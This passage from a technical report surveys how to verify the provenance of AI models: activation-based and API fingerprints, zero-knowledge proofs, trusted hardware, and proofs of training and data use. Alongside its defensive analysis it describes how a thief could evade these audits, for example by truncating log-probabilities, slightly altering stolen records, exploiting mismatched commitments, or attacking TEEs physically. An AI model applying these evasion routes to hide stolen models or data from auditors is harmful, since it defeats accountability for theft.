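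Coslett also uses a fingerprint taken from the model's internal activations. *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* calls this one "structural" and the gap-based one "functional". The structural fingerprint depends on the size and direction of the activations for each token. It stayed stable under training that did not wreck the model, even when the training was designed to move it towards that of another model in the same family. The functional fingerprint faded in the distillation experiments described earlier.

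Tiers 2 and 3 rely on the structural fingerprint. The results from commercial services use the functional fingerprint, so they are only indirect evidence for Tiers 2 and 3.

### Fourteen commercial models

Coslett tested the functional fingerprint on 14 models sold by OpenAI, Google and xAI, recording each model's reference fingerprint in three separate sessions. Each model had its own threshold. Each in turn served as the model a provider claimed to be running, with the other 13 as impostors. No impostor passed in any of the 182 comparisons.

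Even if the 182 comparisons were independent, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 1.6%. They are not independent, because they involve only 14 models, so the uncertainty is greater. The distance measure from Coslett's earlier study of six models produced false matches when applied to 14. Coslett replaced it, but the new measure could also produce false matches in a market with hundreds of models.

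The test needs at least seven log-probabilities per token, so a thief could defeat it by reporting only the top five, or none. It still works with speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. Using speculative decoding moved the fingerprint by about a tenth of the typical distance between models.

These experiments show that the fingerprint can detect whether a service has swapped one known model for another. Theft is harder to detect because a thief usually modifies the model, and a fingerprint that sharply distinguishes a provider's models from one another might not match a modified copy to its original.

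Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, studied the harder problem with a different measure, which needs only one log-probability per token. They tested 182 variants from six model families. A randomly chosen descendant outscored a randomly chosen non-descendant from the same family 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. But the measure could not identify which descendant a service was running or reconstruct a family tree, and system prompts written to defeat it succeeded. They conclude that such evidence is good enough for screening but not for definitive attribution.

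Some signatures are harder to forge than others. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* uses the fact that a model's possible logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on its weights. Each full set of log-probabilities carries this signature, and working out the ellipse from a production-size model's answers is currently infeasible. However, whoever verifies the signature must have the ellipse, much like a shared password, so the owner would have to entrust it to the judge.

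### What a student inherits from its teacher

Coslett trained 24 student checkpoints to test whether distillation leaves a trace in the functional fingerprint. The teachers came from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and the four student models had roughly 0.5 to 2 billion weights. Some students learned from the teacher's probabilities and others only from its text.

Measuring inheritance by how much closer the student comes to its teacher can mislead, because a student can move towards its teacher, overshoot, and end up farther away. Suppose a student's fingerprint starts at (0, 0), the teacher's is at (1, 0), and training moves the student's to (2, 0.5). The student has moved almost straight towards the teacher, but its distance from the teacher has grown from 1 to 1.12.

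Coslett therefore measures the angle θ between the student's movement and the direction of the teacher. If b is the starting distance from the teacher, m the distance the student moved and s its final distance from the teacher, then

cos θ = (b² + m² − s²) / (2bm).

In the example the cosine is 4 / 4.12, or 0.97, where 1 would be a movement straight towards the teacher. In one of Coslett's experiments the student ended up further from its teacher even though the cosine was 0.91. Among the 14 checkpoints from late in training, every cosine exceeded 0.8, and 13 exceeded 0.85. The effect also appeared when the student and teacher came from different model families, most strongly in a small Llama model trained by a Mistral teacher.

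But a high cosine does not uniquely identify the teacher. In Coslett's earlier distillation experiments, an attacker tried to make a student resemble an unrelated decoy model, and the student appeared to move 69.4% of the way there. Most of this movement was coincidental, because the decoy lay within 7.8 degrees of the direction in which ordinary distillation was already moving the student. An angle of 7.8 degrees has a cosine of 0.99, so the directional measure would also have implicated the decoy. Coslett concludes that models cluster by ability rather than by the company that made them. Anyone who uses this test to accuse a developer should therefore also report the cosines for several capable models that had no part in the training.

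Even a correct result would establish only distillation, not derivation from stolen weights. The structural fingerprint is more relevant to stolen weights. Its stability under distillation suggests that a stolen model would keep it through similar training, although a thief with a large budget could train the model for much longer than these experiments did.

### Tier 1: proving that a hidden fingerprint is close to a public one

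In Tier 1, the owner commits to its model's fingerprint and proves that this hidden list lies within a certain distance of a public list, called the anchor. The verifier chooses the distance. The anchor could be the fingerprint of a suspect model whose weights are public.

Take an anchor (30, 50, 20), a hidden fingerprint (31, 48, 22) and a maximum distance of 4. Real fingerprints are longer and contain fractions, which the prover can scale up to whole numbers. To avoid square roots, the owner proves that the squared distance is at most 16:

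(31 − 30)² + (48 − 50)² + (22 − 20)² = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 ≤ 16.

One standard method uses commitments that anyone can add and subtract without opening them:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to each of its three numbers.
2. The verifier subtracts the anchor from them and gets commitments to the differences 1, −2 and 2.
3. The owner publishes commitments to 1, 4 and 4, and proves that each contains the square of the corresponding difference.
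4. The verifier adds these up, subtracts the total from 16, and gets a commitment to 7.
5. The owner proves that this last number is not negative. It commits to the binary digits of 7, which are 0111, and proves that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the committed number.

The verifier sees neither the fingerprint nor the exact distance. The owner must also prove that the three differences are small, because this arithmetic returns to zero at a large prime number, like a clock. If the prime were 13, the squares of the differences 5, 1 and 0 would add up to 26, which counts as 0, so a distant fingerprint would appear identical to the anchor.

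The proof does not show that the hidden numbers came from a model. Since the anchor is public, a dishonest accuser can commit to a copy of it and prove a distance of zero without having trained anything. An accused developer could cheat just as easily by committing to random numbers to prove that its fingerprint is far from the anchor. Tier 1 is therefore convincing only if the verifier already trusts the prover's measurement.

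A commitment dated before the suspect model existed would at least rule out a copied anchor.

### What repeated proofs give away

Each proof hides the fingerprint, but a series of them can reveal it. If the verifier may choose the maximum distance each time, it can ask for a proof at 4, then 3, then 2, and the first refusal shows roughly how far away the fingerprint is. Ten questions are enough to identify one of 1,024 possible distances if each question halves the range.

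Four exact distances are enough to recover the three hidden numbers in the example. The squared distance from (30, 50, 20) is 9. If the verifier moves the anchor to (31, 50, 20), the squared distance falls to 8. For a hidden first number x, the difference between the two is

(x − 30)² − (x − 31)² = 2x − 61.

This equals 1, so x is 31. Moving the anchor's second and third numbers in the same way gives 48 and 22. In general, a fingerprint with K numbers needs K + 1 distances from suitably placed anchors.

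None of this breaks the cryptography. The owner can limit the damage by agreeing on one anchor and one distance per dispute and refusing further questions. A leaked fingerprint would be much less harmful than leaked weights, but a thief could use it to check whether an altered copy still matched.

### Tier 2: letting a protected processor take the measurement

Tier 2 removes the need to trust the prover's arithmetic by moving the measurement into a trusted execution environment. In outline, it could work like this:

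1. The parties agree on a measuring program and a set of prompts, and publish the program's hash.
2. A protected machine loads the program and the owner's encrypted weights.
3. The program checks the weights against the owner's commitment, runs the model on the prompts and computes the fingerprint.
4. The main processor and the graphics processor each sign a report, and the measurement is tied to both.
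5. The verifier checks the signatures and the program's hash, and receives either the fingerprint or a proof of its distance from the anchor.

Coslett ran the measurement on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, in its protected mode, and took 1,536 measurements across six models without a failure. The protected mode did not noticeably change the fingerprints. A common cryptographic root linked the two processors' reports, which makes it harder to combine genuine reports from different machines.

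These tests show that the measurement works in protected mode, but they do not show that it withstands an attacker. The abstract of Coslett's paper also contradicts itself on the status of Tier 2. It first describes the hardware measurement as validated, then classifies Tier 1 as validated and Tiers 2 and 3 as proposed. Perhaps Coslett meant that the measurement works but the complete system does not yet exist. Coslett's profile on a programmers' forum, under the username anthonycoslett, lists a released tool that compares the hashes of model files with a registry, and a protocol for identifying running models that is still "in design".

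The accused could also serve customers a different model from the one fingerprinted in a laboratory. To prevent this, the measurement would have to run on the machine that answers customers, and Coslett has tried something similar. In three experiments, a service switched models while its software credentials and the other identity checks stayed valid, and the structural measurement detected the switch each time. One check took about six seconds on a single graphics processor.

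### Attacks on the hardware

Nvidia's guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published one such attack, TEE.fail, which uses a device they built for less than $1,000. The device sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption always turned the same data into the same scrambled text, the researchers could extract signing keys from Intel's protected environment. With such keys, they could also undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's graphics processors.

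Such an attack requires access to the machine, so where the machine is kept matters. If the owner measures the model on its own premises, nobody else can get at the weights, but a dishonest owner could forge a match. If a neutral laboratory measures it, the owner cannot tamper with the result, but an attacker at the laboratory could read the weights. A court could reduce both risks by placing the machine in a locked room with observers from both sides, though much of the security would then come from the observers rather than the chip.

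Parties in rival countries may not trust the same chip manufacturer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposes a design that doesn't require a chip both sides trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates the powerful computers that repeat a calculation from very simple devices that only hash data, compare it and control what information gets out. Devices on the network record evidence and commit to it, and inspectors later check a random sample in an isolated facility. This requires more equipment and cooperation than Tier 2. The paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for the isolated facility if they become good enough.

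### Tier 3: proving the whole measurement

Tier 3 would prove that the same hidden weights match a given commitment and, when run on the agreed prompts, produce a fingerprint within the allowed distance of the anchor. The verifier would not have to trust the owner or a chip manufacturer. Coslett calls this an open problem and has registered in advance the conditions that would count as failure.

One of these conditions is that converting the model's calculation to whole numbers for the proof must shift the fingerprint by little compared with the distance between the two most similar models in Coslett's collection of 23. If those two models were 0.08 apart, a shift of 0.04 in each fingerprint could make them indistinguishable, while shifts of at most 0.01 would leave them at least 0.06 apart. Tier 3 fails this test if the required precision is unattainable.

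Coslett has since taken a step towards Tier 3 with a very small test model, proving part of the calculation in zero knowledge and leaving the verifier to check the rest directly. A scaling error squeezed the fingerprint's values into a range of about 1.5 bits, or roughly three distinguishable levels, but the values stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 with the correct fingerprint. This is encouraging, but the precision test concerns the distances between models, and two different models could have values in a similar order.

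### What it costs to prove a model's calculation

Almost all the work in Tier 3 would go into proving that the model ran correctly. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes this more manageable by proving each layer separately and linking the proofs with hashes, so that each layer's output must be the next layer's input. On an ordinary processor, a proof for one complete layer took 94 seconds with activations 128 numbers wide. At twice that width, the calculation ran out of memory. For the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 124 million weights, Wang projects that a proof would take about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, or two minutes on 12.

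Systems published later in 2026 are far faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on a single graphics processor. A sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6 cents. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token.

| System | Model | Speed | Hides the weights? |
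|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 0.12 billion weights | About 14 minutes per run (projected) | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 44 tokens per second | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 111 tokens per second | Yes |

Sable is unsuitable for secret weights because each proof reveals a little about them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak them. FlashProve has no such leak, but its hidden commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches.

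At FlashProve's speed, a fingerprint measured over 256 passages of 1,024 tokens would take about 40 minutes to prove on one H100. The owner would also have to commit once to its weights in a form that the proof system can use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proofs about training, reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights for this step, so a model with 401 billion weights would need 14 to 16 hours. Neither time is prohibitive for a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its model. The computation needed to prove a model's calculation is therefore no longer the main obstacle to Tier 3.

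Numerical precision remains an obstacle. Sable and FlashProve both replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's version of Maverick does at about 91–93%. A fingerprint that depends on small differences in activations or probabilities could therefore change noticeably. If both models are available, the examiner can convert them to whole numbers in the same way before comparing them. This doesn't work when the suspect model is available only as a service that runs the original version.

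FlashProve would also need an extension, because by default it proves only which token comes next, while Coslett's fingerprints need activations or the values of several probabilities. The model already computes these, so the extra work should be modest compared with proving the rest of the calculation, but someone would have to build and test the extension.

The proof may also reveal the model's architecture, because the verifier has to know which calculation the owner proved. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, note that existing proofs for image-recognition networks hide the weights but disclose the number and order of the layers. They propose a proof that hides the architecture too. An owner whose architecture is also a trade secret might accept a public proof only if it does this.

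Finally, proofs of this kind do not show whether a model derives from stolen weights. NanoZK ties the provider's answers to a published commitment, but a thief can commit to stolen weights, run them honestly and give a valid proof. Coslett makes this objection to the whole field, and it is a good reason to add a fingerprint.

### Which half of the paradox each tier answers

Coslett lists eight properties that a meaningful zero-knowledge proof of model identity must have and six trust assumptions that the proofs depend on. The design of the tiers determines most of what a verifier has to take on trust.

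| Tier | What the verifier learns | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hidden list of numbers is close to the anchor | The owner's measurement |
| 2 | A known program measured the fingerprint from certain weights | The chip manufacturer and whoever has access to the machine |
| 3 | The committed weights produce a fingerprint close to the anchor | The proof system and the agreed program |

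Each tier also depends on the fingerprint being good evidence. Coslett supports the theory with 352 computer-checked theorems, which make mistakes in the reasoning unlikely. But the theorems start from axioms, and only experiments can show how often unrelated models have similar fingerprints. The experiments on the three tiers are Coslett's own and cover a few dozen models.

*Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* makes a more basic criticism. A finite set of questions cannot show that two models always behave alike, and networks with different internals can compute the same function, so whether two models count as "the same" depends on a standard that people must choose and state. Derivation is less open to this objection because it is a fact about a model's history, but the parties still have to agree on how much resemblance is enough to infer that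 history.

Tier 1 adds little for the owner because it convinces only people who already trust the owner and hardly need a proof. Tier 2 is the most useful at present. If the suspect has published its weights, the owner could have its own model measured on a protected machine and show a court the result without handing over its weights. Tier 3 would extend this to people who distrust the hardware. If the suspect model is secret, all three tiers require the accused to supply an anchor or submit to a measurement, and it can refuse.

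An innocent developer could use Tier 2 or 3 in reverse to prove that its model's fingerprint is far from the owner's. This would reveal neither its weights nor its training data, so it is better than opening its records. But the owner would first have to publish an anchor, and a well-disguised copy could pass the same test. None of the tiers examines training data, so a developer who wants to prove where its weights came from still has to prove how it trained them.

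## Zero-knowledge proofs about training data and training runs

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let an innocent developer prove that it trained its own model without revealing its data or training records. The proof would show that an unbroken series of training steps led from random initial weights to the final ones.

### The statement to be proved

The accused commits to a random seed s, its training data D and its final weights W. Two programs are public: Init, which turns a seed into starting weights, and Step, which performs one training step. The accused then proves that it knows s, D and W that match the commitments and satisfy

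W₀ = Init(s),
Wₜ = Step(Wₜ₋₁, Dₜ) for every step t from 1 to T,
W_T = W,

where Dₜ is the batch of data for step t.

If the statement is true, W does not derive from anyone else's weights. A thief who swapped in stolen weights halfway through would break one of the equations. A thief who started with stolen weights would need a seed from which Init produces them. Such a seed almost certainly doesn't exist, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit seeds but 2^(112 billion) possible files of 7 billion 16-bit weights. The proof also covers every step exactly, unlike proof-of-learning, which re-runs a sample of steps and tolerates small differences.

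However, the equations hold for any training data, including text generated by a stolen model. A thief who distilled a stolen model in private could therefore give a valid proof, which would correctly show that the new model's weights don't derive from the stolen ones but wouldn't reveal the theft.

A thief could also invent data that steer the training towards the stolen weights, as in the forged training records described earlier. The thief could prove these steps in zero knowledge because they are real training steps on the committed data, and nobody could notice odd values because the data are hidden. Reproducing billions of weights this way would be very hard, but the thief needs only a model that works about as well as the stolen one.

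A dated commitment to the training data helps the accused if it predates the owner's model, because text that existed before a model cannot have come from it. Otherwise, the accused has to prove something about the data's contents.

### A bank that suspects a model of using its records

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines a proof of training with a check on the data. In its example, a bank suspects that a fintech company trained a model on stolen customer records. To prove it, the bank would have to show the records to an auditor, which could harm its customers again.

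Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the bank to the purposes for which it collected the records. Sharma sees a conflict between this restriction and a duty, which Sharma reads into the same article, to be able to demonstrate that someone misused the records. That reading overstates the law, because the article requires a company to demonstrate its own compliance. Disclosure can also be lawful. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a civil court may order a party to produce documents containing personal data, provided it weighs the interests of the people concerned. But a court that must limit disclosure to what is necessary has a good reason to prefer a proof that discloses no records.

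The protocol involves the bank, the company that trained the model (the trainer) and the auditor:

1. The bank turns each of its records into a 48-byte key, arranges the keys in a tree of commitments and publishes the root of the tree, which fixes the whole set.
2. Before training, the trainer publishes commitments to its own data table, one for each column (such as age or credit limit) and one for each row (a customer).
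3. The trainer trains the model and produces a proof for each step.
4. The bank derives a key from each of the trainer's row commitments and proves whether that key is in its tree.
5. The auditor checks the trainer's proofs and the bank's.

The bank has to publish its root first. Otherwise, it could copy the trainer's keys into its own tree and claim every record, because adding a key doesn't require knowing the record behind it.

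### Proving one training step

Take a model that predicts y as w times x, with w = 1, and two records, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 3). The model predicts 1 and 2, so both errors are −1. The gradient is the sum of each error times its x:

(−1 × 1) + (−1 × 2) = −3.

With a step size of 0.1 and the gradient averaged over two records, the new weight is 1 + 0.1 × 3/2 = 1.15. Anyone who knows the gradient can check this calculation. The trainer has to prove that −3 is the correct gradient sum without showing the records.

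Sharma uses sumcheck, a method that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single random point. Each round halves the table by blending its two halves in random proportions, so a table of 256 records takes eight rounds. The auditor then uses the column commitments to check the one remaining value. The trainer adds random numbers that sum to zero to hide the individual terms without changing the total.

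The trainer also has to prove that each error equals the prediction minus the true answer. Sharma found that the linear-regression verifier did not check this, so a trainer could have made up the errors. Sharma added the check.

This design hides only the data. The auditor uses the model's weights at every step, so the design would not suit an accused developer that wants to protect them.

### Results and the missing link

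Sharma tested the protocol on linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model, using records of credit-card customers at a Taiwanese bank. With 23 features and 256 records, proving one training step took about 3 seconds and produced an 80-kilobyte proof, which took half a second to check. The membership check added 20 kilobytes and about 4.5 milliseconds per record, though other measurements in the thesis range from 3.7 to 7.9 milliseconds.

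In a separate test, between 5% and 100% of the trainer's 4,096 records came from the bank, and the auditor identified every one correctly. But nobody tried to cheat, so the test shows only that the protocol works when everyone follows it. The prototype generates its public parameters from fixed text strings, and anyone who knows the strings could in principle forge proofs.

For all 30,000 customers in the collection, Sharma estimates about six minutes per step, or ten hours for 100 steps. That would be acceptable in a legal dispute over a small model.

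More seriously, nothing proves that the trainer's column and row commitments contain the same data. The training proof uses the columns, while the membership check uses the rows. A dishonest trainer could therefore pass both checks by committing to the columns of the stolen table it trains on and the rows of a harmless one.

Sharma states this as an assumption and calls the missing link the highest priority for future work. The proposed remedy is to treat both sets of commitments as descriptions of one mathematical surface and check that they agree at a random point, where two different tables would almost never match. Until someone builds this check, a trainer who exploits the gap can evade the protocol, though it can still catch a careless one.

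### A slightly altered record escapes detection

Each key depends on the exact values in a record, and Sharma tested only exact copies. If a thief changes a credit limit from 50,000 to 50,100 Taiwan dollars, the record gets a new key, and the bank will truthfully prove that this key isn't in its tree. The thief could evade the audit by altering every stolen record slightly, with almost no effect on the model.

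An accidental difference could have the same effect. The experiments scale each feature so that its smallest value becomes −1 and its largest becomes 1. If the bank and the trainer each scaled features using the smallest and largest values in their own table, the same customer would have different values in the two tables, and the keys would not match.

A more tolerant check would have to measure how similar the records are. With 4,096 records on each side, that would take nearly 17 million comparisons, and the parties would have to agree on how similar two customers' records can be by chance.

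The keys also leak some information. They can match only if both sides compute them without random numbers, so anyone can guess a record and check it against the trainer's commitments, as with a plain hash. This is impractical for a record with many detailed values but easy for one with a few yes-or-no answers. Sharma suggests adding random numbers to the commitments, but explains in the same thesis that the bank and the trainer would then get different keys for the same record.

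The same kind of check could in principle help with accusations of distillation. The owner would commit to the answers its model had given, and the accused would commit to its training texts. But developers routinely reformat and filter such texts, so exact matching would miss much of what the accused had used, and finding no matches would be only weak evidence that no distillation took place.

### Proving that the result is close to optimal

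A proof of every training step also lets the trainer choose the seed. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained 1,000 models with different seeds and compared them with a reference model. A dishonest trainer could reverse up to 13.4% of the reference model's confident predictions by choosing the most favourable seed. Choosing the seed cannot reproduce stolen weights, but it can bias a model even when every training step is computed correctly.

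Tan and colleagues therefore prove that the finished weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data, however the trainer found them. Their method applies to convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl with one lowest point. Let w be the trained weights, w* the optimal ones, g(w) the slope of the error at w, and λ the strength of a standard penalty on large weights. Then

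‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖g(w)‖ / λ.

Suppose a model has one weight, its error is ½(w − 3)² + ½w², and λ = 1. The slope is 2w − 3, which is zero at w* = 1.5. For a trained weight of 1.6, the slope is 0.2, so the formula guarantees that the optimum is at most 0.2 away. The true distance is 0.1. The verifier can rely on this bound without knowing w*.

The trainer has to prove one calculation of the slope rather than thousands of training steps. In experiments on two simple kinds of model, logistic regression and support vector machines, this made the calculation up to 246 times smaller when written as yes-or-no operations.

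However, the method reveals little about whether weights were stolen. A thief who stole both the weights and the data could give a valid proof without training anything, because the stolen weights would be close to optimal for the stolen data. Ordinary language model training also isn't convex. It can end at many different points, and a slope near zero does not show which point is best or how the developer reached it.

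### Linking a language model's answer to a dataset

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) also avoids proving every step, but it is designed for language models. In the paper's example, a doctor asks how long a hospital's breast-cancer patients can expect to live and wants proof that the answer comes from a model trained on the hospital's approved records. The system links the answer to a committed model, and the model to a dataset whose description an authority has signed.

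According to Sharma, this approach represents fine-tuning as the difference between each layer's weights before and after it, and takes under 3.3 seconds in total for models with up to 8 billion weights. It is fast because it does not check the training steps. Namazi and colleagues describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data.

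That guarantee is much weaker than the equations an accused developer would want to prove. Any two sets of weights have a difference, whatever caused it, and *ZKPROV*'s definition of fine-tuning takes the starting weights as given, even though they could be stolen. Showing that a model used an approved dataset also doesn't show that it used nothing else.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

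FlashProve, the fastest system described earlier for proving a model's answers, can prove 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as answering, so at the same efficiency a proof of training would cover about 37 tokens per second. The same processor could train the model on roughly 4,000 tokens per second. Proving a training run would therefore take around 100 times as much computation as the run itself, which would cost about $10 billion for a $100 million run.

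Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a proposal from June 2026, would avoid most of this cost by checking random samples:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a single hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step and links them in a chain.
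3. Devices on the cables between machines hash the traffic, which makes it harder for the trainer to invent a run that never took place.
4. Once the chain is fixed, the auditor opens a committed random seed that determines which values to check.
5. The trainer repeats the selected calculations and proves in zero knowledge that the sampled values follow from one another.

The auditor never sees the data, the weights or the specification. The proof covers the rounded arithmetic that the processors performed, rather than a version converted to whole numbers. Training must therefore give exactly the same result each time, and this requirement slowed a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6–8.2% in tests on eight processors. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead for the trainer of 2–10%. A suggested mix of checks would add about $326,000 to the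 cost of a $100 million run. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

### What random checks can miss

If a share f of the values is wrong, k random checks miss every wrong one with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. When 1% of the entries in a block of numbers are wrong, 4,605 checks miss them all about once in 10²⁰ attempts. When 1% of training steps are wrong, checking 1,000 steps misses them all about four times in 100,000.

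A thief needs to insert stolen weights only once, so an auditor who checks 1,000 of 100,000 training steps at random has a 1% chance of catching the false step. The auditor can't choose the steps with the largest weight changes, as an auditor can in proof-of-learning, because the weights are hidden.

A cheaper check at every step might solve this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a single operation costs up to about $12, so an auditor could check a few weight updates at each of the 100,000 steps for about $1.2 million. Stolen weights would differ from the expected ones almost everywhere, so even a small sample would expose the swap. The thief would then have to invent gradients to explain the jump, and other checks could target those gradients.

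The auditor would have to do this during training. One copy of the weights is about 810 gigabytes at this scale, and the proposal keeps only the last 100 steps unless the trainer can reconstruct older ones exactly.

The starting weights are a more basic problem for an accusation of theft. The trainer commits to them, but the proposal's security analysis does not cover where they came from. A thief could start from stolen weights, commit to them, train them further by the rules, and pass every check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a possible extension to address this, but it would first need an exact public description of how developers generate random starting weights.

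Until then, the auditor could ask for a proof of the model's loss before the first training step. A model that guesses evenly among 100,000 tokens has a cross-entropy loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, while a trained language model's is far lower. But a thief could scramble one layer of the stolen model to raise the loss, then let training repair it. Generating the initial weights with a public program from a committed seed is much safer.

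### Open problems and the gap in scale

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight, in the processors' own arithmetic for a model with at least a million weights. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also need a faster way to make attention layers repeatable and a reliable way to match network traffic to the numbers inside the model.

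Hardware errors also make training runs hard to verify. A run of this size may have hundreds of silent errors, which the hardware doesn't report, and even one looks the same as deliberate tampering. An auditor that rejects every error could fail an honest trainer, but tolerating errors could let a dishonest trainer hide tampering among them.

The proposal covers only the main training phase of models that use all their weights for every token. It would need to be extended to cover Solar Open, which uses only some of its weights for each token, as well as reinforcement learning and training spread over several sites.

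Sharma and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe two earlier systems, Kaizen and VeriLoRA, which prove larger calculations than the Delft protocol does.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma's protocol | Training steps of linear and logistic regression | 23 features | 3 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Training steps of an image classifier | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step |
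| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| The 2026 proposal | Samples from a full training run | 405 billion weights (planned) | 7 hours for a full step on 1,024 processors (estimated) |

VeriLoRA's 13 billion weights overstate how much training it can prove, because LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA also starts from an existing model, so proving the fine-tuning cannot show that the model originated independently. Kaizen proves changes to all the weights, but the planned model has about 40,000 times as many weights as Kaizen currently handles. Even at Kaizen's current size, proving 100,000 training steps one after another would take almost three years.

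### The trainer has to cooperate from the beginning

An owner cannot produce any of these proofs about a rival's model, because only the trainer has the data and the intermediate weights. The trainer must also publish its commitments before and during training. A developer that did not prepare usually cannot repeat the run later to produce the proof, because ordinary training is not exactly repeatable and the new weights would differ from the published ones.

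As with a fingerprint proof, the final commitment must also match the published weights or, if the weights are secret, the weights the service uses to answer customers.

A thief can decline to provide such a proof unless a government requires it. Innocent developers that trained their models before the tools existed would also have no proof to offer, so the lack of one cannot count as evidence of theft until such proofs become routine.
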